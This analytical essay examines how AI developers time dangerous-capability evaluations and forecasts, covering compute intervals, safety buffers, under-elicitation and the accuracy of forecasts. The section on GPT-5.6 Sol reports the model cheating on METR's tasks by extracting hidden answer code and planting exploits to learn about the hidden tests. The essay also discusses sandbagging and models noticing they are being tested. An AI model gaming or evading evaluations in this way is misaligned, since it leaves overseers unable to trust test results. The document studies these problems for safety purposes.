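Limit evals are too slow and expensive to run every few months. Karnofsky sees them partly as a backstop in case capabilities advance rapidly, and partly as a target for designing cheaper tests. Testers can check in days for a skill that the limit eval requires, and a model without that skill would fail the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still not be dangerous in the real world, but no practical test remains to show this. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

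The difficulty comes when a model passes the cheap tests before anyone has finished the limit eval, as happened at Anthropic with biology. A developer could shorten the wait by recruiting participants, booking laboratories and getting legal approval for the limit eval while its models still fail the cheap tests. A forecast is useful here even if it is off by several months, because preparing too early costs money but does not delay a training run.

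### Gains that effective compute does not count

An interval in effective compute made most sense when models improved mainly through larger pre-training runs. Anthropic left post-training gains to its calendar rule.

In principle, a developer could convert gains from reinforcement learning into effective compute too, by asking how much more pre-training would have produced the same scores. The answer would depend heavily on the task. Suppose reinforcement learning improves a model's coding as much as 9x more pre-training would, and its biology not at all. If the developer gives the two fields equal weight and averages them on a logarithmic scale, the combined gain is

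√(9 × 1) = 3x

This is below the 4x trigger, so the developer doesn't run a new comprehensive test, even though the model's coding ability is well past the point where one was due. A separate trigger for each dangerous field would catch this.

Longer reasoning is harder to account for using effective compute, because it needs no further training. The same weights can solve harder problems when a user pays for more computation per question. A model that fails a task on a tester's budget of $10 might succeed on an attacker's budget of $1,000 with the same effective compute. Testers therefore have to try several budgets and check whether the score is still rising at the largest. They should also test again when running the model becomes much cheaper, since more people can then afford the larger budget. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a new ability such as extended reasoning may need its own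 assessment even if the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

A developer could ignore compute and test whenever measured capability has grown by a set amount, such as a doubling of the time horizon. This would count gains from any source, but the developer would have to measure the horizon to know it had doubled, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Effective compute still works as a trigger during pre-training, combined with a new test after any large reinforcement-learning run. To cover improvements that trigger neither test, the developer also needs to set a maximum time between tests, and six months is a long gap at recent rates of progress.

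## How much tests fail to bring out

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do the task, but a model that fails may be incapable, or the testers may not have found the way to make it succeed. An evaluation gate lets training continue when the model fails such tests, so it works only if the testers have tried hard enough to make the model succeed. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

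OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the result of any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, replies that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The review is right that a gate needs an upper bound. If the threshold on the laboratory test is 75 percent and a model scores 60, its true figure could still be 80. Before letting the model through, the developer also needs some idea of how far above 60 that figure could be.

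### Why a model fails a test it could pass

Refusals are the easiest cause of underestimated capabilities to remove. OpenAI runs its tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that such tests are worth running even if users are very unlikely to get around the safeguards, because the results help people prepare for the worst case.

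Poor prompts and tools are harder to spot. To act on a computer, a language model needs scaffolding, a program that passes its actions to the machine and returns the results. METR (2024) ran the same model in different scaffolds, and the model did noticeably worse in two public ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, than in METR's own very simple one. A tester who had tried only the public scaffolds would have underestimated the model without seeing any sign of a problem.

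A model may also run out of computing time. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures this in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's set of narrower hacking tasks, about 8 percent of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve. As in the data Bova used, longer tasks take more computing, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

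A larger token budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In hacking, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to a model's score. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 5 points, the next 5 points require a budget of 4 million, and the 5 after that require 8 million. Testers have to set a limit, and AISI stopped testing Claude Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens while the model was still improving.

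Sometimes a model fails a test because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI uses the word "sandbagging" for a model's ability and tendency to respond to evaluations significantly differently from how it performs under real conditions. If OpenAI found sandbagging, it would look for an elicitation method that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

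Testers have no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. To match what attackers could do, OpenAI's testers use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, and its framework suggests also fine-tuning the model if the company will release the weights. Testers can apply this standard on the day of the test, but attackers can keep working on the model for years with methods that nobody had at release.

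### Testing a half-trained model

An experiment METR ran in March 2024 indicates roughly how much a test can miss when it is run on a checkpoint before post-training. METR tested successive versions of GPT-4, in the same basic scaffold, on 195 tasks such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one and answering difficult science questions.

The raw pre-trained model succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks. The post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38 percent, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

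METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act independently before they evaluate it. It also tentatively concluded that once someone has done this competently, dramatic further gains are not easy to find. The experiment may exaggerate what post-training added, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It may also understate the gains that remained, because METR could not fine-tune with full access to the weights and the tasks were not particularly dangerous. The experiment also predates the models that OpenAI and others have trained to reason at length, and that training brought another large gain.

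Scores from models that haven't been post-trained can also be misleading, because they can fall as models get larger. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that pre-trained models often score below others that used less training computation, whereas the best scores after post-training rise consistently with computation. The paper compares finished models, not checkpoints from one run, but its results give developers a reason to distrust a flat or falling score from a checkpoint that hasn't been post-trained.

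The usual remedy is to give a copy of the checkpoint some quick post-training before the test, as Anthropic promised in 2023. Under METR's guidelines (2024), the goal is a score that represents what the model could do with plausible amounts of later improvement. Quick post-training will still fall short of the developer's final post-training, so a mid-training test underestimates the finished model even if the testers make no mistakes.

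### The gap as a multiple of training computation

Percentage points on one test cannot be compared directly with a safety buffer stated in effective compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, supply a conversion. They take a model trained with computation C and measure its score with some improvement, such as a new tool. Then they estimate the computation C′ that a model without the improvement would need for the same score:

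compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one example, a small model writes 100 solutions to each math word problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge solutions picks the best. With this method, the small model beats one that took about 26 times as much computation to train. The fine-tuning takes only about 0.05 percent as much computation as the original training, but each answer then takes about 200 times as much computation as before.

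Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. They cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, which many companies and any government could pay.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these multiples. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their data from papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Many of the gains are also narrow. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, produced a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Finally, a developer can't simply multiply the gains together, because each new improvement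 to the same task probably adds less than the one before.

A newer estimate covers reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the training computation and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and models, the central estimate was that reasoning training improved scores as much as a 10-fold increase in training computation would have, with a range from 1x to 100x. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the training computation. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly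 uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models shared the same pre-training.

METR's results for GPT-4 can go through a similar conversion, very roughly. METR found that OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did, and Davidson and colleagues put the difference in training computation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at about 10x. If 25 points are worth 10x, METR's further 8 points are worth

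10^(8/25) ≈ 2x

So testing an untuned checkpoint might have understated capability by a factor of 10 or more, while testing the released model in a basic scaffold might have understated it by only about a factor of 2.

The amount a test misses depends on how much the omitted techniques, including those nobody has invented yet, would add on the particular dangerous task. None of these multiples is necessarily that amount. For example, testers who already use the 100-solution method have captured its gain.

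### What a fivefold gap does to a sixfold buffer

Anthropic's original schedule combined a 4x testing interval with a 6x buffer, so the latest possible alarm came at 4T, with the threshold at 6T. Suppose the testers have missed techniques worth 5x on the dangerous task. A model that they place at 4T is then really at

5 × 4T = 20T

This is more than three times the threshold. Anyone who has the model and knows the missing techniques already has the dangerous capability when the commitment is triggered.

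A shorter interval helps only while the gap is small. Tests can give warning only if the interval multiplied by the gap is less than the buffer.

| Untapped ability | Real level when tests show 4T | Interval that uses up the whole 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4T | 6x |
| 1.5x | 6T | 4x |
| 2x | 8T | 3x |
| 5x | 20T | 1.2x |
| 10x | 40T | No interval is short enough |

At a gap of 1.5x, the 4x interval uses up the whole buffer. At 5x, the developer would have to test more often than every 1.2x. In the earlier example, where training adds T every 15 days, the model grows from T to 1.2T in three days. At 10x, a model that tests just below T is really at almost 10T, so even continuous testing gives no warning.

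The alternative is a larger buffer, which Davidson and colleagues recommend for this reason. They suggest creating it by lowering either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of tasks a model must pass. With a 4x interval and a 5x gap, the buffer has to exceed 20x. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a 20x buffer puts the trigger about 16 months before the threshold, compared with about 10 months for a 6x buffer. If the gap is small, a developer whose safeguards are not ready could lose many months of harmless training. An evaluation gate is therefore still possible despite under-elicitation, but the developer has to choose between missing some dangers and stopping for many false alarms.

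### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and found that the result depended on how it scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same kind of scaffold. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work.

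| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon at 50 percent success | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the reliable range |

With a doubling time of four months, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes almost 11 months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 18. Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a defect. Such an attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR needed most.

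METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put Sol below the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement as well, though OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. So when the direct measurement failed, METR relied partly on an extrapolation from earlier models. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

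METR also observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had reported in September 2025 that as training proceeds, a model can begin to reason more often about being tested.

For now, METR takes some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since a developer that catches overt cheating would probably catch more serious tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't settle whether such models had improved or were hiding their misbehavior, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. This seriously limits evaluation gates, because they rely on reassuring test results.

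### Whether weak tests favor forecasting

Errors in test scores carry over into the forecasts based on them, and can grow as the forecast extends further ahead. A developer that cannot trust its tests therefore cannot avoid the problem by relying on forecasts instead.

AISI's work on token budgets shows how tests can understate what models can do. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours at an 80 percent success rate. With 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, from tests at 2.5 million tokens, that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. With a trend 60 percent steeper, it would double about every 2.9 months.

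| Budget per task | Horizon now | Growth in a year | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 5.9x | about 12 hours |
| 50 million tokens | 14 hours | 17x | about 240 hours |

The two doubling times come from slightly different periods, so the table is only an illustration. In it, a test result that is too low by a factor of 7 today leads to a forecast for next year that is too low by a factor of about 20. A new test next year on the same small budget would also be wrong, but the testers could raise the budget and see the difference at once.

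A forecaster can add an allowance for what the tests missed. In the laboratory example, each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points, so techniques equivalent to a 5x increase in effective compute add about 23. This raises the forecast for the planned model from 65 percent to 88, past the threshold of 75, and the run may not start. An evaluator can make the same correction, raising the latest model's score from 45 percent to 68. The safety buffer already serves this purpose, so forecasting has no special advantage here.

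The difficulty for both is choosing the number. Two researchers, Eli and Joel, tried to forecast future post-training gains in compute-equivalent terms on the Alignment Forum, but warned that their preliminary work contained a lot of guesswork. Estimates of general progress are a poor substitute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including post-training. Some of that progress comes from better pre-training, which can't improve existing weights, so a factor of 16 would probably be too large an allowance for a year of improvements to a finished model.

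Forecasting has one advantage here, which is that it can draw on the work of many developers, whereas the testers of a new model have only their own techniques and a few weeks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits its curve to nearly the best scores anyone has reached after post-training, for each amount of pre-training computation. Such a curve can also expose a weak test. If the forecast range for a new model is 53 to 79 percent and it scores 40, the developer should look for poor elicitation or sandbagging before accepting the result. However, the curve won't reflect a technique that nobody has found yet.

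The main defense of repeated testing is that developers and outside testers find such techniques largely by working on existing models. When AISI raised the token budget for one recent model, the model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The weights had not changed, so the smaller budget had hidden the sixfold difference. A developer that retests its released models with every new technique builds a record of how much earlier tests missed, which it can use to set the buffer for the next model or the allowance in the next forecast.

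Retesting does not help if a model recognizes every round of tests and hides the same ability each time. When testers underestimate a model for more ordinary reasons, the value of retesting depends on who controls the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer who serves a model from its own computers can monitor how customers are extending it and block an enhancement that looks dangerous. The developer could then manage with a smaller buffer. A developer that has published the weights can still learn from a retest that it underestimated the model, but it can only apply the correction to its next model.

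## How wrong forecasts of dangerous capabilities are

A forecast gate compares one prediction with one threshold, so its reliability depends on the size and direction of forecast errors near that threshold. In the laboratory example, the developer predicts that the planned model will score 65 percent, and the threshold is 75 percent. If the finished model scores 72, the forecast was 7 points too low, but the model is still below the threshold and no harm results. If it scores 77, the error is only 5 points larger, but a gate that relied on the central estimate would have let a dangerous model through. If the forecast is above the threshold but the model would have scored below it, the gate blocks a harmless run.

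Few people have published forecasts of dangerous capabilities that others could later check. Most of the forecasting record covers benchmarks for coding, hacking and AI research, which are related to dangerous capabilities but much easier to score.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI reported an early success in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted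 on the easiest group.

OpenAI restricted this method to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. A dangerous capability that no small model shows would fall outside that set. OpenAI also registered its HumanEval predictions during training, whereas a gate would require them before training started.

One task in the same report, Hindsight Neglect, went against its trend. It asks whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $100 and a 10 percent chance of losing $5 is worth taking even if the bettor happens to lose, because its average gain is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $5 = $89.50. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples the model sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose, so the model may learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Performance on this task had fallen as models grew,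 until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted a score that was far too low.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent and the most likely wrong answer 25 percent, while a larger model gives them 40 and 45 percent. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers.

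### Predictions for the start of 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on past data. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They then fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted how the best models in the next group would score on six benchmarks. The method they went on to use has the same two steps as the laboratory example, but it starts from the release date instead of computation. Its general score is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so this result is weak evidence of how large the error would be a year ahead.

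Methods that started from training computation did worse, with a typical error of 10.5 points for the best of them, compared with 8.2 for the best method that started from the release date. This is awkward for a forecast gate because a release date reflects everything the field improves over time but can't distinguish a developer's 2x run from its 4x run. A developer that knows its own methods may forecast more accurately from computation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

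In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used their method to predict the best scores in January 2026. Around the same time, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Median survey forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
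| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | None | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a respectable record for a survey, but the worst miss was on hacking, the most dangerous skill in the table. If a gate's threshold had been 75 percent on Cybench, both central forecasts would have put the best models safely below it, but the models would have crossed it within the year.

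The trend forecast for RE-Bench was also far too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, about a year after they actually did. The forecast's 95 percent interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the right date but covered almost eight years. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because most of their data predated models trained to reason at length.

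Elicitation made a larger difference than any of these errors. The 87 percent forecast for SWE-Bench Verified assumed the best available tools and prompts. With the simple setup that Pimpale and colleagues built, the forecast was 54 percent, and the date for reaching 90 percent moved from March 2026 to January 2028.

### Questions closer to a real threshold

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30 percent chance, and it happened. The forecasters did better on cybersecurity and model autonomy. They gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from "low" to "medium" and a 65 percent chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both rose.

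Epoch AI read the forecasters' explanations and found that many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. This is better evidence of error than the outcome alone, since an event given a 30 percent chance will sometimes happen. Epoch AI also cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, drastically underestimated that help. The survey's participants weren't skeptical about AI in general, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

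A panel of experts did worse at forecasting AI performance on hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of the panel, conducted between November 20 and December 20, 2025, about the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

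The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models might score lower on a harder set. The set was also small. According to a comment on the institute's post, it had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The best score by a single model therefore rose from one problem to five, but the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to at least five. The forecast was still much too low, but the gap looks smaller when counted in problems.

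Some forecasts were too high, including OpenAI's prediction for the easiest HumanEval problems and both forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, which were off by 6 or 7 points. In both cases the models were already doing well and had little room left to improve. All the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-Bench Verified could together solve only 87 percent of the problems, so to reach the forecasts of 87 and 88, one model would have had to solve about as many as all of them combined. The underestimates were larger and came where models still had far to go. Progress sped up during this period, so anyone who extended an older trend was likely to predict too little, but in a slowdown the same methods would predict too much.

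### A steady average and sudden jumps

Averages over many benchmarks have been much easier to predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines them into one general score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A line drawn through OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 in September 2024) and GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) can serve as a check. Extended to June 2026, it gives 162.4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model that month, scored 162.5. (These scores come from a later table, so a forecaster in 2025 would have worked from slightly different ones.)

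Even the average left its trend once, growing about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Extending the old rate from the best model of April 2024 gives a forecast of about 138 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The 12-point error equals about ten months of progress at the new rate. The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which few forecasters could have predicted from the data they had.

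Hacking ability has been harder to predict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* measures the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

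In this setup, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings. If each doubling took 8 months, a model would reach 8 hours around the start of 2029, and if each took 4.7 months, around September 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, but these caveats can hardly account for an error of more than a year.

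AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Such a check can show that a past trend is robust, but not that it will continue. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that the evidence doesn't establish when AI will reach any particular threshold. A forecast for a named model can also go out of date before the model is released. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in AISI's Cooling Tower attack, but a later one finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

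Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped even more. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it tests general learning, not a dangerous capability. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the best verified score on June 30 as 1.5 percent. A forecaster who expected the score to keep tripling every three months would have predicted about 3 percent for early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent.

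That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the minimal software that connects every model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, but the older scores did not use such a system. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives scores for two models in between. Comparing those scores with Epoch AI's general scores shows how a good forecast of the average can still lead to a poor forecast of one capability.

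| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same general score, but one scores about 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and the other about 8 percent. The general scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the two models may differ more than the table shows. Still, a forecaster who had predicted the general score perfectly would not have known which ARC-AGI-3 result to expect.

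Part of the jump comes from the scoring. The foundation squares a model's efficiency, so a model that needs four times as many actions as a person to finish a level gets about 6 percent for it, and one that needs twice as many gets 25 percent. Models also play the levels in order, and in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the score. A model that always gets stuck after the first level can score at most about 7 percent, however close it comes to solving the second.

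OpenAI had also complained in July about the standard harness, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning. The underlying ability probably grew more smoothly than the scores did. But a commitment's threshold would also be a test score, and a forecast-based trigger would depend on predicting that score. ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people even after they learned to win, but Astra with OpenAI's memory system used fewer than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

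### How large a run an uncertain forecast allows

A developer might forecast the effective compute at which a model will reach the capability threshold. Errors in such an estimate tend to multiply rather than add, so forecasters often assume that the true value is log-normally distributed, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the standard error is a factor of 3, the threshold has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a third of the central estimate and three times it.

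The developer accepts a 5 percent risk of crossing. Five percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors below the center, so for a standard error of a factor s, the run has to stay below the central estimate by a factor of

s^1.645

For s = 3, that is 3^1.645 ≈ 6. The table applies this to a developer whose next run will use four times the effective compute of its latest model. The last column is for a threshold whose central estimate is 20 times the latest model's effective compute.

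| Standard error | Required distance below the estimate | Nearest estimate that allows a 4x run | Risk from a 4x run if the estimate is 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | about 2x | 8x | under 0.01% |
| Factor of 3 | about 6x | 24x | 7% |
| Factor of 10 | about 44x | 177x | 24% |

With a standard error of a factor of 1.5, the gate is practical, because the developer can make its 4x run unless the forecast puts the threshold less than 8x away. With a factor of 3, an estimate of 20x narrowly rules out the run, and the developer would have to cut it to about 3.3x. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the developer would have to stop taking fourfold steps about 17 months before the dangerous capability is expected. With a factor of 10, it would have to stop about 28 months before, and an estimate of 20x would rule out even repeating the latest model's training run.

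That last result is odd because the developer can test the latest model. If tests reliably show that the model is below the threshold, the developer can discard the part of the distribution where it has already crossed, and the 24 percent risk falls to about 16 percent. The 4x run is still far too risky for this gate, but testing has improved the forecast without a better theory of scaling.

Nobody has published enough forecasts of this kind to measure their standard error, but the intervals that Pimpale and colleagues gave for their dates allow a rough guess. At ninefold growth a year, the early side of each interval corresponds to a standard error of a factor of about 1.6 for SWE-Bench Verified, 2.1 for Cybench and 4.5 for RE-Bench. Those forecasts were for known benchmarks with existing scores. Forecasting a real danger also requires estimating the benchmark score at which a model becomes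 dangerous, so a standard error of a factor of 3 seems optimistic.

The calculation also assumes that forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. If the developer keeps its distance of 6x but its method puts thresholds twice as far away as they are, the risk of crossing rises from 5 percent to about 16 percent. Given the misses on hacking and biology, a developer should allow for such bias as well as random error.

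### When a rough forecast is still useful

A forecast too rough to justify allowing a training run may still be good enough to justify preparing safeguards, which is how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first planned to use forecasts. Suppose building safeguards in advance costs $10 million, and delaying a finished model until they are ready would cost the developer $50 million in sales. Preparing early is worth the money if the chance of needing the safeguards is above 10/50, or 20 percent. The survey's 30 percent for biological and similar weapons is above that threshold, even though most forecasters thought the increase in OpenAI's risk rating unlikely. The developer would prepare early whether the true chance was 30 percent or 60, so it doesn't need to know which.

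AISI uses its trend to help governments prepare. It could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, but hacking ability was doubling within months in all of its estimates. It concluded that organizations should invest in basic security now.

This works less well for safeguards that take years. In September 2025, a developer that trusted a doubling time of 4.7 months would have expected models to handle 8-hour hacking tasks in about 23 months. A two-year security project started that month would have seemed almost on time, but models reached that level at least 16 months before the project could finish. For slow projects, the developer should plan around the early end of the forecast range. A quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030, while the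 median expert expected 33 percent. A developer that had prepared for a score of 60 percent would have been much less surprised by GPT-5.2.

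## What it costs to discover a threshold after crossing it

If the only danger is that customers could misuse a model, a developer can discover a dangerous capability the day before launch and still prevent the harm by cancelling the launch. But some harms are possible as soon as the model exists, and a test before release can come too late to prevent those.

OpenAI describes two ways a model as good at hacking as Astra could do severe damage. Malicious users could direct it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. It could take such unrequested actions during internal development as well as after release. Employees could also misuse a model before release, and thieves could steal its weights.

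| Harm | Possible from | What a test just before release can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Release | Prevent it |
| Misuse by employees | Internal access | Prevent further misuse |
| Theft of the weights | The first useful checkpoint | Prompt better security, but not recover a stolen copy |
| The model's own actions | The first training or test in which it can act on a computer | Prevent further actions |

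Some of these harms are easier to reverse than others. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't take back advice a user has received. Stolen weights are worse because the developer can't withdraw them. Late discovery therefore does the most damage when the harm can happen before release and nobody can undo it.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

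Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer turns on stronger safeguards because it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's tests did not settle whether its new model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but the company ran them before release, in time to prevent misuse by customers. The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had made a rough forecast one model earlier, when it decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 but saw a real possibility that its next models would. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the safeguards "in anticipation of near future model releases".

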